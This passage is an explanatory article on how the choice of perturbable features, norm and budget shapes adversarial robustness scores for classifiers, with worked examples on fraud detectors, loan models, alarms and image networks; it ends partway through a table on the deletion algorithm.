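# Choosing which features to perturb when measuring a model's robustness

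## What a robustness score measures and what the perturbation region is

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "will repay" or "will default". Its robustness is how well its output holds up when noise, error or deliberate tampering changes the input. To measure robustness, a tester must first decide how large a change may be and which parts of the input may change. The choice of parts can matter as much as the size of the change.

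A model's robustness score can depend heavily on which features the attack may change. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to detect fraud on IEEE-CIS, a public table of online card transactions, and then attacked it by changing the columns, moving each numerical column by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. It measured performance by PR-AUC (the area under the precision-recall curve), which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the model ranks more frauds above honest transactions. The network scored 0.433 without an attack, 0.079 when the attack could alter any column, and 0.412 when it could alter only the columns that a fraudster plausibly controls. The network, the budget and the basic attack were the same in both attacked runs, so two testers who chose different columns could reach opposite conclusions about the same model's robustness.

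The restriction does not always help. On Lending Club loan records, the same researchers' network fell from 0.308 to 0.105 with or without it. Zeng and colleagues say the loan and fraud results differ because borrowers control columns that the loan model relies on, while the fraud model gets most of its signal from columns that fraudsters cannot control.

### Features, budgets and norms

A feature is one input variable, such as a pixel, a word, or a column of a table. A perturbation is a list δ of changes, one per feature, that turns the input x into x + δ. The budget ε is the largest total change the tester allows, and a norm is the rule for combining the individual changes into that total. For example, suppose a loan applicant has two features, income and debt, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Raising the income by 0.3 and lowering the debt by 0.4 gives δ = (0.3, −0.4).

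- The L0 norm counts the features that change, here 2. An L0 budget of 1 would permit a change of any size to income or to debt, but not to both.
- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. A budget of 0.5 would rule this perturbation out, though it would permit 0.25 on each feature.
- The L2 norm is the straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L-infinity norm takes the largest single change, here 0.4. A budget of 0.4 lets both features move by 0.4 at once.

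Under L1 and L2 the features share one budget, while under L-infinity each feature has its own, so every extra feature the tester allows to change adds to the total change available.

The choice of norm can change how models rank. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranks image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and a different classifier comes first under each of the four norms. A norm also doesn't measure how much a change alters the meaning of an input. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) describe a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". The L0 change is 1, the smallest possible, but the applicant is now a worse risk, so a lender would be right to refuse the loan.

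### Three families of score

One way to score a model's robustness is to measure how far inputs are from its decision boundary. For each input, let r be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision. *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) averages r over many inputs and uses the result as the robustness score, so a higher score means the model is harder to fool.

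Robust accuracy fixes the budget first and then counts. It is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has done the worst possible within ε. The two scores are closely related, since robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the model gets right and for which r exceeds ε. A curve of robust accuracy against budget, of the kind that *AttackBench* (2024) plots for all four norms, therefore carries the whole spread of distances. (Many papers report the attack success rate instead. As Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, this equals one minus robust accuracy only if the attacker starts solely from inputs that the model had classified correctly.)

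The remaining family of scores uses random perturbations instead of ones chosen by an attacker. The tester records how far the output moves on average, or how often the predicted class stays correct. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the second measure and calls it probabilistic robustness.

Distance and robust accuracy are worst-case measures for each input, because a single bad perturbation can determine the result. The noise score is an average-case measure, and it can be high even when robust accuracy is zero. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, but it kept the right class under 97.64% of random perturbations of radius 0.03, counting only images it had classified correctly to begin with. A version trained on attacked images scored 46.3%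 under AutoAttack and 99.6% under the noise. The two networks' noise scores therefore differ by only about two percentage points, even though the second network is much more resistant to attack.

Robust accuracy takes the worst case within each input's perturbation region, then averages across inputs. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, object that this average doesn't describe the inputs that are easiest to attack. They planted deliberately mislabelled images, chosen for lying near the decision boundary, in 1% of a training set. Under one common defence, attacks on ordinary images succeeded 36.8% of the time, while attacks that tried to restore the planted images' true labels succeeded 91.1% of the time at the same budget. A mislabelled image is an easy target almost by construction, so the gap doesn't measure the size of a natural weak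 spot, but it does show how fragile a group of inputs can be while the overall figure stays respectable.

### Which features may change

S is the set of features that can be perturbed. The perturbation region is the set of all inputs x + δ where δ is within the budget and is zero on every feature outside S. Testers choose S in several ways.

| Region | Features free to change | Question |
|---|---|---|
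| All-features | Every feature | How bad could it get if nothing were off limits? |
| Top-k | The k features that an importance method ranks highest | Does the decision give way when these features move? |
| User-selected | Features that the evaluator names | What could this attacker, or this kind of data error, do? |
| Complement | Everything except a chosen set | Do the chosen features hold the decision in place by themselves? |
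| Worst k | Any k features, which the attacker picks | Can anyone change the decision by touching only k features? |

Users usually base the region they select on facts about the world. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) requires an attack to leave immutable features unchanged, and lists a patient's blood type, a customer's transaction history and the size of a piece of real estate. An attacker cannot change these in real life, even though a program could edit them in a file. Applicants can use the same kind of constraint as defenders. In *CERTIFAI*, a user can lock features such as race and ask for the closest application that is possible with those features fixed and would get the loan.

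In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) measure robustness separately over the top-k features in a ranking and over the remaining features (the complement). They reason that if the ranking has found the features that matter, a small change to the top-k features should be enough to flip the decision, while a change to only the remaining features should have to be large. For each set S, they compute a restricted distance r(S), which is the size of the smallest perturbation to the features in S that changes the decision.

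The top-k region allows changes only to the k features that a ranking selects before the attack begins, whereas a worst-k attacker may search through every set of k features. An image of 1,024 pixels contains more than 10^41 different sets of 20. Given the same limits on each feature, the top-k region lies inside the worst-k region, so a model can be robust to every allowed change to its 20 top-ranked pixels and still fail when 20 others are changed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies the worst-k region for pixels, where the attacker may set each chosen pixel to any value. This region is hard to search, partly because the usual attack methods rely on small steps, and changing even one pixel completely is a big step.

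### Where the ranking comes from

The quality of a top-k region depends on the quality of its attribution, the score for how much each feature contributed to one prediction. The gradient method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which gives the effect of a very small change. Leave-one-out replaces one feature with a neutral baseline value and records how much the output changes. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, starts from the baseline, switches features to their real values one at a time, and averages the change each feature causes over every possible order. In practice, this average is usually approximated.

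These methods can disagree on very simple models. Suppose a lender's score is 1 if either income or savings passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, and an applicant is well above both thresholds. A tiny change to either feature does nothing, so both gradients are zero. Removing either feature alone also does nothing, so leave-one-out gives both features zero. SHAP gives each feature 0.5, because it averages over the orders in which features can be added, and whichever is added first raises the score from 0 to 1. An attacker would have to lower both features to change the score.

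The choice of baseline can also bias the method. Hsieh and colleagues note that if "removing" a pixel means painting it black, the method favours bright pixels and can overlook a dark dog. Gradients don't need a baseline, but they may poorly predict the effects of large changes. During attacks on nine CIFAR-10 networks, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found correlations of only 0.10 to 0.28 between the gradient's predicted effect of fully changing one more pixel and the true effect.

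### Attacking inside a region

Most of the experiments on restricted regions use projected gradient descent (PGD) or a close relative. PGD looks for a damaging perturbation by taking many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error. Restricting it takes one extra ingredient, a mutability mask m, with a 1 for every feature that may change and a 0 for every frozen one. For an L-infinity budget, each round computes

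δ ← Π(δ + α · m ⊙ sign(∇L))

where ∇L is the gradient of the error, α is the step size, ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, and Π projects the result back into the budget, here by clipping every change to between −ε and ε.

Suppose income is free and credit history is frozen, so that m = (1, 0), with α = 0.04 and ε = 0.1. If the error increases with both features, the raw step is (0.04, 0.04) and the mask reduces it to (0.04, 0). Three such steps would change income by 0.12, so the projection reduces the change to 0.10, while credit history stays fixed. A tester who starts PGD from a random point has to mask the starting point too. If the domain has rules, a further repair can follow the projection. On the Lending Club data, Zeng and colleagues recompute the monthly instalment after each step from the loan amount, interest rate and term, so that the attacked record remains one a lender could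 have received.

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) ran PGD on Lending Club models with and without a mask restricting which features it could change, using 40 steps and ε = 0.1. They measured ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one. It was about 0.90 without an attack and 0.74 when PGD could change any feature. When the mask limited PGD to features an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income and revolving debt, the three models they tested scored between 0.86 and 0.87. The paper does not identify the model that scored 0.74, but all three had nearly the same clean score, so the mask seems to have prevented most of the drop. In the *FraudBench* loan result, by contrast, a mask changed nothing. The two budgets are not comparable, because 0.1 means a tenth of a column's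 rescaled range here and a tenth of its standard deviation in *FraudBench*. The models, masks and measures also differ.

### What an attack proves and what a verifier proves

An attack that changes the decision with a perturbation of size d proves that r is at most d. If an attack fails at that size, r could still be at most d, because a better attack might succeed. Attacks therefore give only upper bounds on the true distance r and on robust accuracy.

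Verification gives a lower bound on r. A verifier takes a network, an input and a region, and tries to prove that no point in the region changes the decision. If it succeeds for every perturbation up to size d, then r is at least d. A simple method pushes an interval of values for each feature through the network, layer by layer, and checks whether the resulting range of outputs could contain a different decision. Freezing a feature is easy with this method because its interval shrinks to a single value. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition in which a tool either proves the property, produces a counterexample or ends without an answer. The third outcome is hard to avoid because the exact problem is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis,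 Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains. Complete verifiers give exact answers but can take exponentially long. Incomplete verifiers save time by overestimating the range of possible outputs, so they fail to certify some inputs that are safe.

The gap between the two bounds depends on the network and the region. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found lower bounds 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds from PGD, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training when every pixel could be perturbed. Much of that gap probably came from the verifier's loose lower bounds. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) had computed exact minimum distances for some small networks, and a gradient-based attack other than PGD often came within 6.6% to 13% of them.

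Attacks can give much looser bounds on robustness in the worst-k region. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that on two networks trained to resist one gradient-based sparse attack, that attack left 75% to 84% of images unbroken, while a random search that ignored gradients left only 35% to 61% unbroken. A tester who used only the gradient attack would have greatly overestimated these networks' robustness. The 0.412 for the masked fraud detector also comes from a single attack. Ten steps of that attack did little damage through the permitted columns, but a stronger attack might do more.

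## The mathematics of restricting the region

Freezing some of a model's features can raise its measured robustness or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. The reason lies in the definition of the restricted distance r(S), which Hsieh and colleagues use to compare importance rankings:

r(S) = min ‖δ‖ such that c(x + δ) ≠ c(x) and δᵢ = 0 for every feature i outside S

Here c(x) is the class that the model assigns to x. If no change to the features in S alters the decision, r(S) is infinite. A perturbation that lands exactly on the decision boundary counts as altering the decision. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) uses the same convention and a more general definition, which may confine the attacker to any set of directions, including ones that mix several features.

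The proof takes two lines. Suppose that T contains every feature in S and perhaps some more.

1. A perturbation that changes nothing outside S also changes nothing outside T, so an attacker who may change T has every option that an attacker confined to S has.
2. Adding options to a list cannot make its smallest member larger, so r(T) ≤ r(S).

If T is the set of all features, then r(all) ≤ r(S) for every S, so a restricted score is an optimistic bound on the all-features score. The same is true of robust accuracy, because any input the model classifies correctly under every all-features perturbation within the budget is also classified correctly under the restricted ones. Whether this optimism does harm depends on whether anyone can change the frozen features. If nobody can, r(S) is the right number and r(all) is too pessimistic.

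*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) studies the highest probability an attacker can give to a chosen wrong class by replacing only the words of a document that are in a set S. This probability likewise never falls as S grows. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a yes-or-no version: if changing the features in a set can flip a prediction, so can changing the features in any larger set that contains it.

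Some results for one region therefore hold for others without further testing. An attack that succeeds by changing only five features also succeeds when all hundred may change, and a proof that no all-features perturbation of size 0.1 works also applies to every restricted region at that budget. The inequality can also reveal a faulty test. If an attack finds a distance of 0.2 on the top five features and 0.3 on all features, the all-features search has failed, because the perturbation of size 0.2 was available to it.

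### The distance for a linear score

Monotonicity gives only the direction of the effect, but for a linear score a short formula also gives its size. Let f(x) = w·x + b, where w has one weight per feature and the features can take any value. The sign of f decides the class, so the margin |f(x)| is how far the score must move to reach the boundary.

A perturbation confined to S changes the score by w_S·δ, where w_S keeps the weights in S and drops the rest. Hölder's inequality limits this change:

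|w_S·δ| ≤ ‖w_S‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

To flip the decision, the left side has to reach |f(x)|, so ‖δ‖_p must be at least |f(x)| / ‖w_S‖_q. Some perturbation always attains the limit, which gives

r(S) = |f(x)| / ‖w_S‖_q

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the q-norm of w as the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has p-norm at most 1. This is the most that an attack with one unit of budget can change the score.

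| Norm of the budget | Dual norm of the weights | The attacker's best use of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Sum of the absolute weights | Move every feature in S by the same amount |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared weights | Move each feature in proportion to its weight |
| L1 | Largest absolute weight | Spend everything on the heaviest feature |

The L0 norm has no such formula. If feature values have no limits, a large enough change to any one feature with a non-zero weight will flip a linear decision, so the L0 distance is 1 for every region that contains such a feature.

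Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, derive the all-features version of the formula and use it to build an attack on neural networks. The attack approximates the network as linear around the current input, moves the input to where the boundary would be under that approximation, and repeats until the class changes. The formula is exact only for linear scores, but it can be a reasonable guide to networks when the budget is small. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports that the average size of a network's gradients, which take the place of the weights, closely matches its measured vulnerability.

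### A model with 100 features

Suppose a linear model has 100 features, five with a weight of 1.0 and 95 with a weight of 0.1, and the input has a margin of 1.45. Ranking the features by weight puts the five heavy ones on top, and a tester might well call the other 95 unimportant.

Under L-infinity, the formula divides the margin by the sum of the weights, which is 5 for the five heavy features and 9.5 for the 95 light ones. Under L2, it divides the margin by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is √5 for the heavy features and √0.95 for the light ones.

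| Features free to change | L-infinity distance | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.10 | 0.594 | 1.45 |
| Top 5 | 0.29 | 0.648 | 1.45 |
| Other 95 | 0.153 | 1.488 | 14.5 |

Under L-infinity, an attacker who can change only the 95 "unimportant" features needs about half the budget of an attacker who can change only the top five. Under L2, with the same model and input, the first attacker needs more than twice the budget of the second.

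The reversal occurs because each norm adds up small weights differently. Under L-infinity, 50 features of weight 0.1 match the five heavy ones, because 50 × 0.1 = 5. Under L2, 500 are needed, because each light weight contributes only 0.01 after squaring. The model has 95 light features, which is enough under L-infinity but far too few under L2. Under L1, no number of light features would be enough, since only the heaviest weight counts.

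*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses the L-infinity case to explain why models with many inputs are easy to fool. Many changes, each too small to notice, can add up to one large change in the output. If the typical weight stays the same size, the total effect grows in proportion to the number of features. The growth is slower in neural networks before training, where *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* proves that, for many standard designs, the sum of the absolute gradients grows as the square root of the number of inputs. At that rate, a network with four times as many pixels would be about twice as vulnerable to L-infinity changes. A top-k region leaves out most of this effect because it freezes the many features that each matter a little.

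### Why separate passes do not add up to a joint pass

A tester worried about the frozen features might run a second test on them. Suppose the L-infinity budget for the 100-feature model is 0.12, and a test passes if no allowed perturbation flips the decision.

- Changing the top five moves the score by at most 0.12 × 5 = 0.60, well short of 1.45, so the model passes.
- Changing the other 95 moves it by at most 0.12 × 9.5 = 1.14, so the model passes again.
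- Changing all 100 moves it by up to 0.60 + 1.14 = 1.74, so the model fails.

Together, the two tests cover every feature and allow the full change at each one, but neither includes a perturbation that changes both groups at once. The same thing happens at every budget from 0.10 up to just under 0.153. Random noise of up to 0.12 per feature would almost never flip this decision, because the random changes mostly cancel.

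For a linear score, the distances of two groups A and B with no features in common combine by an exact rule. Under L-infinity,

1/r(A and B together) = 1/r(A) + 1/r(B)

In the example, 1/0.29 + 1/0.1526 = 3.45 + 6.55 = 10, which is the reciprocal of the joint distance, 0.10. Under L2, the values of 1/r² add instead. The gap between separate and joint tests is therefore smaller, and only budgets between 0.594 and 0.648 pass both separate tests but fail the joint one. Under L1, there is no gap for a linear score, because an attacker gains nothing by spreading the budget, and the joint distance is the smaller of the two separate distances.

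Under L-infinity, testing features in smaller groups overstates robustness even more. If a tester changes one feature at a time, the smallest distance in the example is 1.45, on any of the heavy features. All 100 tests would pass at a budget of 1.4, although a joint change of 0.10 is enough to flip the decision. For a linear model, one-at-a-time tests can overstate robustness by a factor of up to the number of features, a maximum reached when all the weights are equal. For nonlinear models, this factor has no limit, as the redundant alarm below shows.

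### A ranking that picks the wrong feature

The 100-feature example assumes that the ranking is right and shows that the top features may still not be the main danger. A ranking can also put the wrong features on top. One common method, gradient-times-input, multiplies each feature's gradient by its current value. Take the score

f = 3a + b − 0.5, at the input a = 0, b = 1

The score is 0.5. Feature a gets an attribution of 3 × 0 = 0 and feature b gets 1 × 1 = 1, so a top-1 region contains only feature b. Flipping the decision by changing only feature b takes a change of 0.5, while changing only feature a takes 0.5/3 = 0.167. The top-1 test therefore makes the model look three times as robust as it is against an attacker who may change any one feature.

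In this case the attacker has to lower a below zero. If a were the brightness of a pixel, which cannot be negative, that attack would be impossible and b would be the right choice. But if the weight were −3 instead of 3, the attacker could raise a by 0.167 with the same effect, and gradient-times-input would still assign a score of zero to a.

The method was built for another purpose, which doesn't make it faulty. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish local attributions, which describe the effect of tiny changes around the input, from global ones, which describe how much each feature contributes compared with a baseline. Their example is a model of an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. If x₁ is 100,000 and x₂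 is 1,000, the first investment contributes 105,000 and the second only 10,000, but an extra unit of money adds almost ten times as much in the second. The first investment therefore explains most of the capital, but someone trying to change the total with a small sum would choose the second, and an attacker with a small budget is in the same position.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that gradient-times-input implicitly compares the input with a baseline of all zeros. A feature near zero therefore gets little credit, however steep its gradient. A zero baseline makes some sense for images with a black background, but many kinds of data have no natural zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies gradient-times-input to Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations. Two of the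 three variables receive little attribution whenever they pass near zero, and the system never visits the all-zeros baseline.

Switching to a more elaborate method may not help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, on a linear model, every method satisfying three common axioms reduces to gradient-times-input. One of these axioms, completeness, requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. Hsieh and colleagues prove that, even on nonlinear models, integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input) and the version of SHAP that uses a single baseline both give zero to a feature at its baseline value. In the example, both methods would rank b first if the baseline were zero. If the baseline were 0.5 for each feature, a would get 3 × (0 − 0.5) = −1.5 and b would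 get 0.5, so a would rank first by size. The distances of 0.167 and 0.5 are the same under either baseline.

For a linear score with no limits on feature values, the plain gradient ranks features correctly because it is the list of weights. The features with the k largest absolute weights give the smallest r(S) of any set of size k under the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm. Curvature removes this guarantee, even with a single feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Moving x from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 0.993 to 0, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so both the gradient and gradient-times-input make the feature look nearly irrelevant. The gradient is small because the output is saturated, meaning it has levelled off, so small changes in x have little effect even though larger ones have a lot. If the decision changes when the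 output falls to 0.5, the linear formula, with the gradient as the weight, predicts a distance of about 14.6, while the true distance is 0.86.

### Redundant features

A top-k test can miss a vulnerability when two features do the same job, even if both are important. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two sensor readings exceeds 0.5, and both readings are 0.9. An attacker who controls only one sensor cannot silence the alarm with any reading, because the other sensor keeps it on, but an attacker who controls both can silence it by lowering each reading by 0.4. Under L-infinity, the restricted distances r(first) and r(second) are therefore infinite, and r(both) is 0.4.

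A top-1 test would find no attack, even if it were run separately on each of the two sensors, and no finite correction factor could turn those results into the true distance. With ten redundant sensors, a test on any region that leaves out even one of them would also miss the attack.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small neural network with the same structure as the lender who accepted either income or savings. Gradients and one-at-a-time changes again give both inputs zero importance. Methods that start from a baseline, such as SHAP, can detect redundant features, but they split the credit among them. Ten redundant sensors would each get a tenth of the credit, so an independent feature with a modest effect of 0.15 would rank above all of them.

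Neighbouring pixels often carry much the same information, so images may be especially prone to this problem. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey patches of several sizes and recorded how much each patch changed the output. Only the larger patches produced a map that focused on the main subject.

An obvious remedy is to reverse the test and perturb everything except the feature under study. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) does this by measuring how far the best perturbation can push a rival class above the current one, then freezing a group of features and measuring again. The group's importance is the drop between the two measurements. On the alarm, with a budget of 0.5, the attacker can push both readings down to 0.4, which is 0.1 below the threshold. With one sensor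 frozen at 0.9, the alarm stays 0.4 above the threshold. Freezing either sensor makes a difference of 0.5, so both count as important.

The reversed test can also miss dangerous sensors. Suppose the alarm sounded only if both readings exceeded 0.5. Lowering either one by 0.4 would then silence it, so each sensor would be dangerous by itself. But freezing one would make no difference, because the attacker could use the other, so each would have an importance of zero. Fel and colleagues' method can also freeze the two sensors together, which would reveal the danger, but someone has to think to group them.

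### Searching for the worst k features

Given these failures, an alternative to ranking features is to search directly for the k features that give the smallest r(S). This is easy for some models, such as a linear score, where it only takes sorting the weights. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, give a similar shortcut for linear models whose features are all 0 or 1. Each feature can then move in only one direction, so they calculate how far flipping it would push the score toward the opposite decision, sort the features by that amount, and flip the top k, skipping any that wouldn't push it that way. If those flips don't change the decision, no set of up to k flips will. They also give an efficient method for decision trees.

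Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks, even those with only a few layers. Checking whether a proposed set of flips works is quick, but no known method finds such a set efficiently for every network. Their proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for at most k points in a graph such that every line between two points touches a chosen one. A neural network can represent this problem with one feature per point, all starting at 0, and an output of 1 only when every line has at least one end set to 1. Flipping k features then changes the output exactly when those k points touch every line. Whether one flip is useful depends on the other flips, so scoring each feature separately can't be relied on to find the answer.

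Lei and colleagues similarly find that, for text, choosing the best m words to replace is NP-hard, even for some convex classifiers, which are otherwise among the easier models to analyse. If an attacker uses a linear approximation of the classifier, each word's effect becomes a fixed number, and the attacker can again choose words by sorting these effects. But replacing a word is rarely a small change, so the approximation may be poor.

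A model with only 100 features has about 75 million sets of five to try, so the usual compromise is greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the feature that helps most given those already chosen. Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value if the attacker's success function is submodular, which means that a feature never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller set contained in it. Lei and colleagues prove that two simplified kinds of text network have this property. Even then, greedy selection may miss an attack that would succeed. If the best set of words could raise the wrong class's probability to 0.75, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach only 0.47, which would not flip a two-class decision.

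Submodularity can fail in very simple models. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) gives an example with two features and a logistic model, which passes a linear score through an S-shaped curve. Each feature starts at −1, and choosing it moves it to +1. Choosing the second feature alone raises the model's error by 0.57, but choosing it after the first raises the error by 1.43. Submodularity does not allow a feature's gain to grow as others are chosen. Greedy selection would still find the best set here, because the underlying score is linear, but the 63% guarantee no longer applies. *Greedy PIG* (2023) notes that a weaker form of submodularity also gives greedy selection a guarantee, and that deciding which assumptions are realistic is a major open problem.

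Greedy selection can fail completely when features are redundant. If the alarm has a third feature c and its score is max(a, b) + 0.2c − 0.5, then the score is 0.4 at a = b = 0.9 and c = 0. A tester wants to find the worst two features to perturb under L-infinity.

| Features free to change | Distance |
|---|---|
| a alone, or b alone | Infinite |
| c alone | 2.0 |
| c with a, or c with b | 2.0 |
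| a with b | 0.4 |

Greedy selection takes c first, since it is the only feature that has any effect by itself. Adding a or b then doesn't reduce the distance, so the chosen pair has a distance of 2.0. The worst pair, a and b, has a distance of 0.4, so greedy selection makes the model look five times as robust as it is. An attacker who could change all three features would need a distance of only 0.333.

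Hsieh and colleagues met the same difficulty on real images. Their modified greedy method, Greedy-AS, tries each candidate with random groups of unchosen features as well as the features already chosen, and keeps the candidates that help most on average. In the three-feature alarm, a would sometimes be tried together with b, so its average would include their joint effect. They measured r(S) as the selected set grew from 5% to 45% of the pixels and summed the results into one score, which is lower when the method finds more vulnerable pixels. On handwritten digits, plain greedy selection scored 171.56, only slightly better than a random ranking at 193.75, while Greedy-AS scored 82.81. These distances are upper bounds found by attacks, but a gap this large is unlikely to come from the attack alone.

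The improvement requires a lot of computation. Fel and colleagues estimate that explaining a single image takes more than 50,000 attacks. Their own method uses verified bounds instead of attacks. Even Greedy-AS is not guaranteed to find the worst set, so its result is best read as an upper bound on the worst-k distance.

### Why scores at different k or under different norms are not comparable

Each top-k set contains all the smaller ones, so r can only fall or stay the same as k rises. A model tested on its top 20 features will therefore tend to look weaker than an equally robust model tested on its top five. In the 100-feature example, how much the score falls depends on the norm.

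| k | L-infinity distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.648 |
| 20 | 0.223 | 0.639 |
| 50 | 0.153 | 0.621 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.594 |

Between k = 5 and k = 100, the L2 distance falls by only 8%, while the L-infinity distance falls by about two thirds. A tester who used L2 might therefore conclude that five features account for nearly all the risk, which would be badly wrong for L-infinity.

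Using the same k for two models doesn't make their scores comparable either, if the models have different numbers of features. Fawzi and colleagues confine the attacker to m directions in a d-dimensional space, chosen at random rather than by importance. They find that the L2 distance grows by a factor of about √(d/m), so confining the attacker to 1% of the dimensions makes the distance about ten times as large. The result is accurate enough to be useful for linear models once m reaches a few hundred, and it extends to nonlinear models whose decision boundary is nearly flat. In experiments on image networks, the measured distances closely matched the estimates. By this rule, 20 random directions would multiply the distance by roughly 2.2 in a model with 100 features and by roughly 7 in a model with 1,000. Much of the difference between two restricted scores can therefore come from d and k.

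The factor applies to random directions, each of which mixes all the features. Random sets of features can give quite different distances. In the 100-feature example, the factor is √(100/5), which gives an L2 distance of about 2.7 for five random directions. But about 77% of random sets of five features contain none of the heavy ones, and for those sets the distance is 6.5. A tester judging whether a top-5 score of 0.648 is remarkable would do better to compare it with scores for random sets of five features from the same model than with a score from another model.

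Scores under different norms measure different things, and the ratio between them depends on k, so no single factor converts one column of the table into the other. For any perturbation of k features, the L2 size is at least the L-infinity size and at most √k times as large. The top-5 distances of 0.29 and 0.648 describe the same perturbation, which moves each heavy feature by 0.29 and so has an L2 size of 0.29 × √5 = 0.648. For all 100 features, the smallest L-infinity perturbation moves every feature by 0.10 and has an L2 size of 1.0, whereas the smallest L2 perturbation has a size of 0.594 and concentrates on the heavy features.

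Changing the norm can even reverse which of two models is more robust. Suppose one linear model puts a weight of 3 on a single feature, another puts a weight of 1 on each of five features, and both have a margin of 1. Under L2, their distances to the decision boundary are 1/3 = 0.33 and 1/√5 = 0.45, so the second is more robust. Under L-infinity, the distances are 0.33 and 1/5 = 0.20, so the first is more robust. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* shows that, for data a linear model can separate, the most robust linear classifier fits the data with the smallest weights, as measured by the dual of the attacker's norm. The most robust classifier can therefore differ from one norm to another.

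## Formal proofs about which features must stay fixed

Importance rankings and greedy searches can both miss the features an attacker would use. For a given input and perturbation budget, a verifier can prove which features must stay fixed for the decision to hold. Most of this work comes from researchers who want to explain predictions, and they call these sets of features explanations. Each set also defines a perturbation region in which the other features can vary within the budget without changing the decision.

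### Sufficient and contrastive sets

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines two kinds of feature set, called distance-restricted because both depend on the budget ε as well as the input and the norm.

- A set is sufficient if, while its features stay fixed, no change to the other features within the budget alters the decision. A sufficient set with no feature to spare is an abductive explanation.
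- A set is contrastive if some change to its features within the budget alters the decision, and no smaller set contained in it can do the same.

S is sufficient when the restricted distance r exceeds ε on the complement of S. It is contrastive when r(S) is at most ε but removing any feature from S raises the distance above ε. The full set of features is always sufficient because it leaves nothing to change, so only minimal sufficient sets are informative.

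A contrastive set is an attack surface from which no feature can be dropped. An attacker who controls all of its features can change the model's decision within a given budget, but controlling only some of them, and nothing else, is not enough. Contrastive sets for the same input can differ in size, so one may have two features and another fifty.

These definitions correctly handle the redundant alarm, on which the top-1 test failed. At a budget of 0.5, the alarm's only contrastive set is the pair of sensors, and either sensor is sufficient by itself. If the alarm instead needs both readings to be high, each sensor is contrastive by itself and only the pair is sufficient.

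### The deletion algorithm

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the usual way to find a minimal sufficient set. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing each feature, it uses a verifier to check whether changing the free features together can alter the decision. If the verifier proves that no such change can, the feature stays free. If the verifier finds an attack, the algorithm fixes the feature again. This takes one verifier call per feature.

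Suppose a fraud detector flags a transaction when its linear score is above zero, and one transaction scores 0.55. The score has four features, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: the amount (weight 5), the distance from the cardholder's home (3), the frequency of recent purchases (3) and the newness of the account (1). The transaction's values for all four features are well above zero. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.1, a fraudster can change each feature by up to 0.1, and so can lower the score by 0.5 through the amount, 0.3 through distance, 0.3 through frequency and 0.1 through newness.

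| Feature tried | Free during the check | Largest fall in the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
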